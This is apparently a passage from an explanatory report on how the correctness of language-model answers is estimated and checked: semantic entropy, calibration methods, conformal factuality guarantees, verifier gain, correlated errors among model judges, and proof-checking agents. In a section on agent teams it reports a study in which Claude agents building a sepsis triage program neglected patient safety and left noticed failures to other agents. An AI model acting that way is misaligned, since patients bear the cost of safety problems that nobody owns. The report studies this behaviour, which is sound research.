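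The score also applies to the question as a whole, not to any particular answer. In the example, it is 0.80 whether the user receives an answer from the group of seven or the odd one out. Farquhar and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by grading a separate answer sampled with little randomness, which is likely to agree with the largest group.

Semantic entropy was tested on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using 400 questions from each of five collections, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school arithmetic. The background passages that come with some of the questions were withheld to provoke more errors. Over the 30 combinations of model and collection, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe trained on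 400 questions. The probe did worse still when its training questions came from a different collection, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

Paragraphs are harder to compare, because a model may begin a biography with the person's family in one attempt and their career in the next. For biographies of 21 people, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's text into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the entropy of the answers, averaged over its questions. This ranked claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were likely to be true. It also did better overall than a version of P(True), although P(True) did slightly better once the most doubtful fifth of the claims were removed.

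Those figures come from 2023 models, and later comparisons are less one-sided. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals* found that the consensus signal had high resolution, which favours repeated sampling. But Xi and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on trivia, far above the 0.687 from 2024. Like semantic entropy, the probe mostly separates easy questions from hard ones.

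On classification tasks, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the ranking of repeated sampling depended on how they drew the curve of accuracy against rejections. Sampling yields only a few distinct scores, so many answers tie and the curve has few real points. Sampling ranked best of the methods they compared when they joined these points with straight lines, but worst when they used steps, which give no credit for cut-offs inside a group of tied answers. They recommend steps because a user who sets a threshold on the score can't split a tie.

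Grouping can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a British satellite broadcaster launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

*SeSE* (2025) describes kernel language entropy, a remedy by Nikitin and colleagues that replaces all-or-nothing groups with degrees of similarity. It puts the similarities between answers into a matrix *K*, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1, and computes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. The entropy is 0.69 for unrelated answers (*s* = 0) and 0 for identical ones (*s* = 1). At *s* = 0.8, perhaps a fair value for the two dates, it is 0.33. The method still can't detect a wrong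 answer that the model repeats, because ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong.

### From a score to a probability

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to fit a score to the record. A classifier, or a language model choosing among options, computes a raw score *z* for each option and converts these scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides them all by one number *T*, so the confidence in the chosen option becomes

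$$q = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Values of *T* above 1 pull the probabilities towards an even split, and values below 1 push them towards 0 and 1. With two options, a probability of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 between the raw scores. At *T* = 2 the gap halves to 1.47 and the probability falls to about 0.81. A program finds the *T* that gives the highest probability to the outcomes in the record. Kadavath and colleagues used temperature scaling to correct a model trained as a chatbot, dividing its raw scores by 2.5.

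Platt scaling is meant for two outcomes, such as right and wrong, and fits two numbers:

$$q = \sigma(az + b)$$

Here *a* plays the same role as 1/*T*, while *b* moves every probability in the same direction, which suits a judge that is too lenient at every confidence level. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.62 and a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.27. Temperature scaling cannot change a confidence of 0.5 at any temperature.

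Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It sorts the marked answers by score and, wherever a higher-scoring group did worse than the one below it, merges the two and gives both their average accuracy. If five answers in rising order of score were wrong, right, wrong, right and right, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. This method can correct a distortion of almost any shape, but with few labels it assigns probabilities of 0 or 1 based on only one or two answers, as it does here.

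How much data a method needs depends mostly on how much it has to fit. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) measured how much data Platt scaling and isotonic regression need. scikit-learn's documentation cites it for a rule of thumb that isotonic regression does at least as well as Platt scaling with more than about 1,000 marked examples. With fewer, isotonic regression tends to overfit and Platt scaling is safer.

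The best-known comparison, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), covers classifiers of images and short texts. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), in per cent, for five of these classifiers. Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling by letting each option's raw score affect the probability of every other option.

| Task | Options | Labels for fitting | Before | Temperature | Isotonic | Matrix |
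|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, good or bad | 2 | 872 | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| News articles by topic | 20 | 2,259 | 8.02 | 4.11 | 5.52 | 9.10 |
| Small images by object | 100 | 5,000 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 4.99 | 25.49 |
| Photographs of birds by species | 200 | 2,897 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 5.22 | 21.13 |
| Photographs by object | 1,000 | 25,000 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.77 | failed |

Adjusting a single number removed most of the error in four of these five cases. Guo and colleagues trace much of the overconfidence to a late stage of training, when a network already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. The network can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, so its confidence rises faster than its accuracy on new examples. Dividing all the raw scores by a single *T* above 1 therefore corrects much of the overconfidence.

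With 100 options, matrix scaling has to fit 10,100 parameters from 5,000 labels, and it made calibration worse. Isotonic regression treats each option as a separate yes-or-no problem, so it had about 14 photographs of each bird species. Deciding whether a language model's answer is right is a single yes-or-no problem. The film reviews are therefore the closest parallel, and the choice of method hardly mattered for them.

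Checking the fitted confidence scores also requires graded answers. Showing, at the usual 95% confidence level, that answers scored at 90% are right between 87% and 93% of the time takes nearly 400 graded answers at that score alone.

None of these methods makes a score much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order as long as *a* is positive, so AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression keeps the order too but turns some neighbours into ties, which can change AUROC slightly. Temperature scaling never changes which option the model chooses, and with two options it also keeps the answers in the same order.

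With more than two options, answers to different questions can swap ranks in confidence. Suppose the model gives an answer to one question 0.60 and splits the rest evenly among three rivals, and gives an answer to another question 0.58 with all the rest on one rival. At *T* = 2, the first falls to 0.41 and the second only to 0.54. Such swaps use no new evidence about either answer, so there is little reason to expect them to help. Like the relabelling of the hundred answers, fitting improves calibration but barely changes resolution.

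### A threshold with a guarantee

Some users want a cut-off with a known error rate more than a probability for each answer. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any score, provides one. For each of *n* marked cases, it works out how strict the cut-off would have had to be to avoid an error. It sorts these values from lenient to strict and, for a tolerated error rate α, takes the value at rank

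$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With *n* = 99 and α = 0.1, this is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th value.

If the next case comes from the same source as the 99 marked ones, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined order. The 90th value is a strict enough threshold for 90 of those places, so it is strict enough for the next case with a probability of 90%. This proof assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. It assumes nothing about how the model works or how good the score is.

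When the record is small, the threshold has to be strict. With nine marked cases and a target error rate of 10% (α = 0.1), the threshold is the strictest of the nine values. With eight cases, the rule requires a ninth value, which doesn't exist, so the only safe choice is to withhold every answer. A target of 1% requires at least 99 cases.

Conformal prediction usually returns a set of options, such as a list of diagnoses that includes the right one 90% of the time. A language model could write too many different paragraphs to list, but Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* that a vague statement already stands for a set. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers every birthplace in the state, including the true one, Sinking Spring Farm. An answer with details removed covers more possibilities, so it is more likely to be true.

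Their method, conformal factuality, works as follows:

1. A language model splits each answer in the record into separate claims.
2. A scoring method gives every claim a number. The most effective one has the model write five more answers and counts how many of them contain the claim.
3. People mark each claim true or false.
4. For each answer, a program finds the lowest threshold above which every claim is true.
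5. The program sorts these thresholds and takes the one at the conformal rank.
6. For a new answer, it deletes every claim that scores below that threshold, and a language model joins the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose an answer has five claims with scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and only the one scoring 3 is false. To remove it, the filter needs a threshold of 4, which also deletes the two true claims with lower scores. If the scores ranked every false claim below every true one, the filter could delete only the false claim.

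Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 prompts from each of three collections. Fewer than a third of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, the share of fully correct answers rose by about 15 percentage points when the filter removed a quarter of the claims. On maths problems, it rose by about as much when the filter removed a tenth. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept the description of his career.

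Deleting claims works better for biographies than for arguments, because the steps of an argument depend on one another. In one of the maths examples, GPT-4 had to add *i*⁵, *i*⁻²⁵ and *i*⁴⁵. It evaluated *i*⁻²⁵ as *i* instead of −*i*, so its total was 3*i* instead of *i*. Deleting the wrong step and the wrong total leaves two true statements but no answer. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the guarantee to reasoning by counting a step as sound only together with the steps that support it.

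### What the 90% covers

The guarantee describes an average over many answers. Suppose nine in ten questions concern famous people and the rest concern obscure people. After filtering, 95% of the answers about famous people contain no false claim, but only 45% of those about obscure people do. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, which meets the guarantee, yet a user who asks about an obscure person has a 55% chance of receiving a false claim.

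Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 8,516 biographies and grouped them by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. A single threshold gave different error rates for different groups, and the biographies were less reliable for people who probably appear less often in the training text. Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per biography because the scores were so weak here that a stricter rule would have deleted too much.

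A filter that uses one threshold for every question can delete too few claims about obscure people and too many about famous ones. Letting the threshold depend on features of the question, such as its topic or how well known the subject is, corrects this imbalance. The guarantee then holds within each group that the designers choose in advance. It can't extend to every individual question without further assumptions, because the method would have to return answers too vague to be useful.

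The 90% is also an average over the records a team might have collected. A team collects only one, and the true success rate of the resulting threshold can be above or below 90%. Under standard theory, a threshold fitted to 99 cases with a 90% target typically has a true success rate within about 3 points of 90%. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 prompts into halves, fitting on one and testing on the other, the measured rate varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each test used only 25 answers.

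An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. If a filter with a 90% target empties 40 of 100 answers and 10 of the others contain an error, it meets the target, but only 50 of the 60 non-empty answers, or 83%, are free of errors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore report how many answers keep at least one claim, and how many of those are fully correct. They also check whether the remaining text answers the question. Although the systems they tested received a reference text with each question, which should make the task easier, high targets often produced empty or useless answers.

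The theorem's guarantee applies only if the calibration answers and the new ones are exchangeable, which can fail when they differ in kind. When Chen and colleagues set their threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to a different model's answers, factuality could fall below the target, most of all in maths.

### Keeping more of the answer

With better scores, a filter can meet the same target while deleting fewer claims. On medical questions, Cherian and colleagues combined four scores, including agreement among repeated answers and the model's own estimate, and learned the weights that kept the most claims. At a 90% target, the combination kept 39% of the claims on average, compared with 24% for agreement alone. Because the scores contain different evidence, combining them can improve the ranking of claims, which temperature scaling can't do.

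Chen and colleagues found that when a reference text is available, a small language model can score claims as well as, or better than, much larger models that state their confidence in each claim. The small model was trained only to judge whether one text supports another, and it compared each claim with the reference. They estimate that it needs about a thirtieth of the compute of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, for the same amount of text. Larger judges weren't reliably better. Within the Qwen3 family, a model with 0.6 billion parameters preserved useful answers as well as one with 32 billion.

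Cherian and colleagues' second method relaxes the target for correctness. It aims to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer and reports the probability of correctness it can support for that answer. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering to a 90% target deleted almost everything GPT-3.5-Turbo had written, while filtering to 63% kept nearly the whole answer. On the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the share of answers that were free of unsupported claims. A 63% probability is a poor basis for a medical decision, even though a patient may prefer a full answer marked 63% to a single sentence marked 90%.

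Filtered text can also read badly, and a language model used to smooth it may add new false claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes avoiding deletion by using the marked cases to calibrate how the model samples its answers, so that the model writes a complete text from a region of high confidence. This leaves no gaps to repair, but the guarantee still depends on the marked cases resembling the new ones.

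### Who marks the record

All of these methods assume that past answers were marked correctly. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their claims themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in paid crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They also had to decide how to label opinions, and counted them as acceptable.

Such care is hard to take with thousands of answers. For the medical questions, Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge whether a reference answer supported each claim, and another language model had written many of those reference answers. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, after comparing its labels with human ones. A 90% guarantee from such a record means that 90% of answers will contain nothing the marking model would reject. If the marking model accepts the same false claim that the generator produces, the claim passes the filter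 and is recorded as a success.

The statistical approach therefore depends on an outside judge. Where a proof checker or test program can mark answers quickly, it can usually check the new answer too, so an estimate is less needed. The approach is most useful where checking is possible but slow. If a doctor takes ten minutes to check an answer, checking 400 takes about 67 hours, but the fitted score can then be applied to any number of similar answers with almost no further work.

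But the record covers only one model, used in one way. A new version may have different token probabilities and activations, and its repeated answers may agree more often, so the old fit may no longer hold and the doctor may have to start again. Some researchers try to share that work across models by training a single correctness model on the records of many.

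## When a second look by a language model helps

Proof checkers can't verify most answers, and people can't grade them all, so developers often ask a language model whether an answer is right. This helps more when judging an answer is easier than producing one, and when the judge and the generator make mistakes on different questions.

Verifier gain measures the benefit. It is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the generator's accuracy without a verifier. If a generator is right with probability *a*, and the verifier accepts a share *r* of the right answers and a share *w* of the wrong ones, then

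$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,r}{a\,r + (1-a)\,w} - a$$

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. It also rejects 6 right answers.

Suppose a second verifier with the same error rates checks the 66 accepted answers, of which 54 are right and 12 are wrong. If its errors are independent of the first verifier's, it accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and 93% of the answers it accepts are right. If it always repeats the first verdict, the figure stays at 82%. Most pairs of verifiers fall between these two cases. If the second verifier accepts 80% of the wrong answers that the first accepted, the figure rises only to about 84%, even if it accepts just 30% of wrong answers overall.

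Verifier gain should also predict how much a system benefits from rejecting an answer and asking the generator again. Lu and colleagues tested this on 144 pairings of 12 models and found that the prediction was more accurate with ten attempts than with three. Verifier gain overstates the benefit when the generator almost always fails on many of the questions, as GPT-4 did on the colouring problems.

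### Is judging easier than producing?

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can improve on their own answers by judging them. They define the generation-verification gap between a generator *f* and a verifier *g* as

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

Here *J*(*f*) is the generator's average accuracy, and *f*<sub>g</sub> is its answers after the verifier has filtered or reweighted them. In the paper's example, a model makes five attempts to calculate what someone earns for 50 minutes' work at $12 an hour. Three give the correct answer, $10. The verifier accepts two of these and one wrong answer, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 points.

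On a single question, this equals verifier gain. But Song and colleagues average the gap over questions, while Lu and colleagues pool the answers to all questions. Only the pooled measure gives a verifier credit for rejecting answers to a question that the generator always gets wrong.

Song and colleagues used models that had completed only the first stage of training. They sampled 128 answers to each question and had a model judge each one. The relative gap is the improvement divided by the room left for it, which in the example is 6.7/40, or 17%. On maths problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with the compute used in the first stage of training, as long as the models reasoned in writing before giving a score. The plain gap showed no such trend, perhaps partly because a more accurate model has less room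 to improve.

On trivia questions, Qwen2 models of four sizes answered between 7% and 41% correctly, and judging their own answers changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Most models also gained nothing on small Sudoku puzzles, which is more surprising because a program can check a finished grid almost instantly. Only the largest models improved. Qwen2 with 72 billion parameters went from 9% to 26%, while the versions with 7 billion or fewer did not improve. Like GPT-4's rejection of correct colourings, this shows that a task can be easy for a program to check but hard for a language model.

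Training can narrow that difference. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* says that models that can produce good solutions often can't grade them reliably without an answer key. When LongCat's developers trained their model to do both, grading typically earned higher rewards than solving, and the added practice in grading helped the model learn problem-solving more quickly.

Checking facts is also less hopeless than the trivia result suggests. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and they retained the ability to confirm it better during later training on unrelated facts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on real data. They could state and confirm recent stock-index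 prices, which many sources report, but could do neither with the most obscure figures, such as old lottery numbers. They could confirm but not state facts that fell between these extremes.

However, Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, which were either right or deliberately altered. If a model would recognise someone's correct birthday but never produces it, the model does not benefit from checking its own answers. Recognition can also be out of date. After further training on a changed fact, the models stated the new answer but often still confirmed the old one.

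### Checking one's own work and other models' work

Song and colleagues mostly had models judge their own solutions. Lu and colleagues compared this with having models judge other models' solutions. They used 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and counted models before and after chatbot or reasoning training as separate families. Every model solved problems from nine benchmarks and judged solutions, reasoning in writing before giving a verdict.

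Three of the benchmarks were artificial: Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Two covered maths, one at school level and one from a harder competition. The others covered common sense, graduate-level science, and exam questions in technical subjects and social sciences.

Models gained least from judging their own solutions, somewhat more from judging those of other models in the same family, and most from judging those of other families. Better solvers were more accurate judges, but they didn't gain more from judging their own solutions. They were more likely to accept a wrong solution if they or a model in their family had written it. Accuracy hides this problem, as it did with GPT-4's verdicts on colourings, because a judge that accepts everything is as accurate as the generator but has a verifier gain of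 zero.

Reasoning training widened the difference. It raised the Qwen3 models' problem-solving accuracy by 35 points on average, but they accepted more of their own wrong solutions. They gained less from judging their own solutions and more from judging those of other model families.

This conflicts less than it seems to with Song and colleagues' finding that self-checking improves as models grow, because they found growth only in the relative gap, while verifier gain corresponds to the plain gap. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for a separate check to find. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The explanation is plausible, but a model can write such phrases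 without checking anything, and four model families are too few to establish a cause.

Checking helped most in mathematics and logic. A reader can test a proposed Sudoku grid or equation without first solving the problem, whereas judging an answer about chemistry usually takes the same knowledge as giving it. Checking helped less with matrix multiplication than with the other artificial tasks, because the obvious way to check a product is to compute it again.

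Using a verifier from a different model family helped less the more alike the two models' solutions were, because the verifier then accepted more wrong answers. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend a verifier that "thinks differently" from the generator.

But independence may not explain all of the advantage of checking across families. A strong model that judges other families is often judging weaker models, which make more mistakes and more obvious ones. In Song and colleagues' tests on school maths, accuracy rose by 25 points when the largest Qwen2 model judged the smallest one's answers, but by only 2 when it judged its own. Accuracy fell by 4 points when the smallest judged the largest. These models all belong to one family, so differences in strength can matter a great deal on their own.

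### Better generators make errors that are harder to find

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the generator's strength from the problem's difficulty. They had 15 models, including GPT-4o, judge one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it.

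Difficulty mainly affected how judges rated right answers, which they accepted less often on hard problems. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, a judge often solved the problem itself and compared answers, so it rejected a right answer when its own was wrong.

The generator's strength mainly affected how often the verifier caught wrong answers. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong model may make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

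That drop removes nearly all the benefit of checking. If a generator is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of right answers, checking raises the accuracy of accepted answers by 21 points when the judge rejects 68% of wrong answers, but by only 2 points when it rejects 17%.

A judge therefore helps most when the generator is weak or middling. On fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers. A better judge isn't always worth paying for. With a strong generator, or on very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o was little better than a judge with 7 billion parameters, because neither helped much. These models are now old, but whoever has the strongest generator still faces this problem, because no stronger judge is available.

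### What a fresh conversation can fix

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. They presented all four options of each question this way. The model would have chosen at most one of them itself, so the extra confidence came mostly from where the answer appeared in the conversation.

The bias was up to 26%, according to the paper's abstract. It was smallest for P(True) and largest when the models chose from words ranging from "very low" to "very high". In a smaller test, GPT-5.2's bias was 8 points for P(True), 11 when it gave a percentage and 22 when it chose words. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in the user's answers.

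The remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user's message before asking how likely it is to be right. This needs no retraining, and it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on the method. Some overconfidence remained, because confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged between 135% and 243% even for answers attributed to the user. Confidence also didn't clearly separate right answers from wrong ones, whether the answers were attributed to the user or to the model.

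Whether a model corrects a mistake also depends on where the mistake appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how often models fixed an error in their own text and the identical error in text from outside, and found an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Inserting a word such as "Wait" after the error prompted many corrections, so the models could often recognise the mistake but didn't act on it. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the same model found more faults when it reviewed a finished text once in a new session than when it reviewed the text twice in the original session, although the language of the review also differed.

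### Mistakes that survive a fresh conversation

Checking an answer in a new conversation won't help if the error comes from faults in the model's knowledge. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about medical images, such as which side of the body shows a finding. Six open models judged wrong answers from themselves and from one another, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them.

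Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors. After the researchers adjusted for some judges being lenient and some errors being persuasive to everyone, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. At those odds, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept between 78% and 93% of comparable errors of its own.

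This is direct evidence for shared blind spots, which Stechly and colleagues' experiments with prepared solutions couldn't provide. The cause seems to be more than a preference for familiar wording, because when Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time.

A more specific check by Jin and colleagues did better. They had the model name a visible difference between the proposed answer and an alternative. A fresh call to the same model, which saw neither answer, then described that feature of the image, and only this description could decide the verdict. In an initial test, the method overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, and 12% of the right ones. A refined version accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the best method that judged without seeing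 the proposed answer. So the same model can add information if it makes a new observation.

The size of these effects may differ in other work. The models were small, and they accepted wrong answers about medical images far more often than about everyday images.

### How much evidence repeated approval provides

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) turns the worry about shared errors into a theorem. Let *T* record whether an answer is right, *G* be the answer, *S* the verifier's score and *Z* a hidden variable for the blind spots that generator and verifier share. The theorem assumes that anyone who knew *G* and *Z* would learn nothing more about *T* from *S*. It then follows that

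$$I(T;S \mid G) \le I(T;Z \mid G)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the score adds about whether the answer is right, for someone who has already seen the answer. It can't exceed the information that knowing the blind spots would add. The same limit applies to any number of repeated reviews.

Treating repeated approvals as independent can therefore create false confidence. In the earlier example, the verifier accepted right answers three times as often as wrong ones, so each independent approval triples the odds that the answer is right. Five independent approvals would raise the probability from 60% to 99.7%, but if the last four only repeat the first, the probability rises only to 82%.

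However, this limit applies only if the verifier's score depends on nothing beyond the answer and the blind spots. The score can depend on other evidence if the verifier recalculates a sum, runs a program or looks at a part of the image that the generator ignored. The limit is also not usually zero. It is zero only if the blind spots add no information about whether the answer is right, but the paper defines them as areas where errors are more common. A verifier that detected such an area could therefore give a useful warning.

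The paper reports no controlled experiments, and it acknowledges that a fresh context removes only the errors that come from the conversation. It explains why repeated approval can be worthless, but only measuring how strongly the errors correlate can show whether it is worthless in a given case.

### Panels of different models

Using several models as judges is one way to get less correlated errors. For a panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) gives the effective number of independent votes as

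$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine model judges, which makes their votes equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent judges with the same error rates would, on average, all be wrong on fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles didn't eliminate the shared errors.

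These correlations also distort comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both missed a four-option question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. A judge that grades other models against its own answers marks their shared mistakes as correct. In these tests, such judges overrated weaker models, especially related ones, and underrated stronger models.

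It may be possible to choose judges whose errors overlap less. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by testing how well a compression program could shrink each pair's texts together, which reveals shared patterns in how they write. They then measured the models' shared errors on ten other benchmarks. The least similar pairs still shared more errors than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

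Tieman and Markou found that similarity of meaning, by contrast, hardly predicted shared errors once they allowed for the models' ability. Lu and colleagues found that it did predict a judge's leniency, but they compared solutions to the same problems, while Tieman and Markou compared answers to unrelated open-ended prompts. The two results are therefore compatible, but it is unclear how much of the effect Lu and colleagues found came from differences in ability.

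### Reviewers in a team of agents

In a team of agents, a second look can fail because no agent treats the whole product as its job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose a balance.

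Teams put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then added reviewers who had to approve each piece of work. They tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work.

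The table shows the average improvement in safety score over the basic team, in percentage points, across five Claude models. The second task was to recommend news articles that attract readers without spreading misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
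| Single agent, no team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did each of these less often, and some that noticed the problem left it to another agent, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents on sepsis. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the difference, because the researchers controlled whether agents worked in teams or alone but only observed how they behaved.

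On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference, and a lead without a document hardly helped. In a third test, on writing consulting proposals, teams again did better when the lead had authority over them, at least with Opus 4.1, which showed the clearest gap. All the agents were Claude models, so teams that mix models from different developers might behave differently. But a reviewer model from another developer would also have missed the sepsis failures if it had read only its assigned file and never run the whole program.

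## How much separation proof-writing systems need

A mathematical proof is a single document that one reviewer can read from start to finish, unlike work divided among a team of agents. Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check directly. But experts can grade these proofs, and developers can compare a language model's judgments with those grades to measure how well it judges proofs, including its own. Developers of proof-writing systems have tried several degrees of separation between the writer and the checker.

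### One model in three roles

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind that runs one Gemini base model in three roles. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser repairs them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution. If the attempts run out first, Aletheia returns nothing.

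The design rests on the observation that the model often overlooks flaws while writing a solution that it can recognise later, when it reads the final text with suitable instructions and without the reasoning that led to it. Feng and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, as Kalai and colleagues argue most tests do. Or the long reasoning may lend misleading support to a wrong solution, making it look more probable than it would by itself.

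The two hypotheses suggest different remedies. If the reasoning misleads the model, hiding it from the verifier should be enough. If training taught the model to bluff, developers should also change what training rewards. Aletheia's results don't show which hypothesis is right, because its verifier both lacks the earlier reasoning and has different instructions.

Experts gave Aletheia 93% of the marks on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It returned solutions to 29 problems and scored 96% on those. Gemini Deep Think, a system that explores many ideas in parallel, scored lower with the same base model at every compute level tested. A newer base model later raised Aletheia's score to 95%.

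Aletheia abstained far more often on PhD-level exercises. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of them, and over 82% of those solutions were right. If those figures were 59% and 83%, it would have solved about half of the exercises and given a wrong solution to one in ten. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in exchange for fewer wrong ones, because experts have to spend time checking each solution.

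Aletheia also attempted First Proof, ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. Two runs, with different base models, returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. For each of the six, most of the experts consulted accepted at least one run's solution, but only 9 of the 12 solutions were right. Of the other three, one had a critical flaw, one was inadequate, and one misread the question, yet all three had passed the verifier. In each case the other run had solved the problem, but experts had to grade the solutions to establish which one to trust.

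### Why most of the Erdős solutions were wrong

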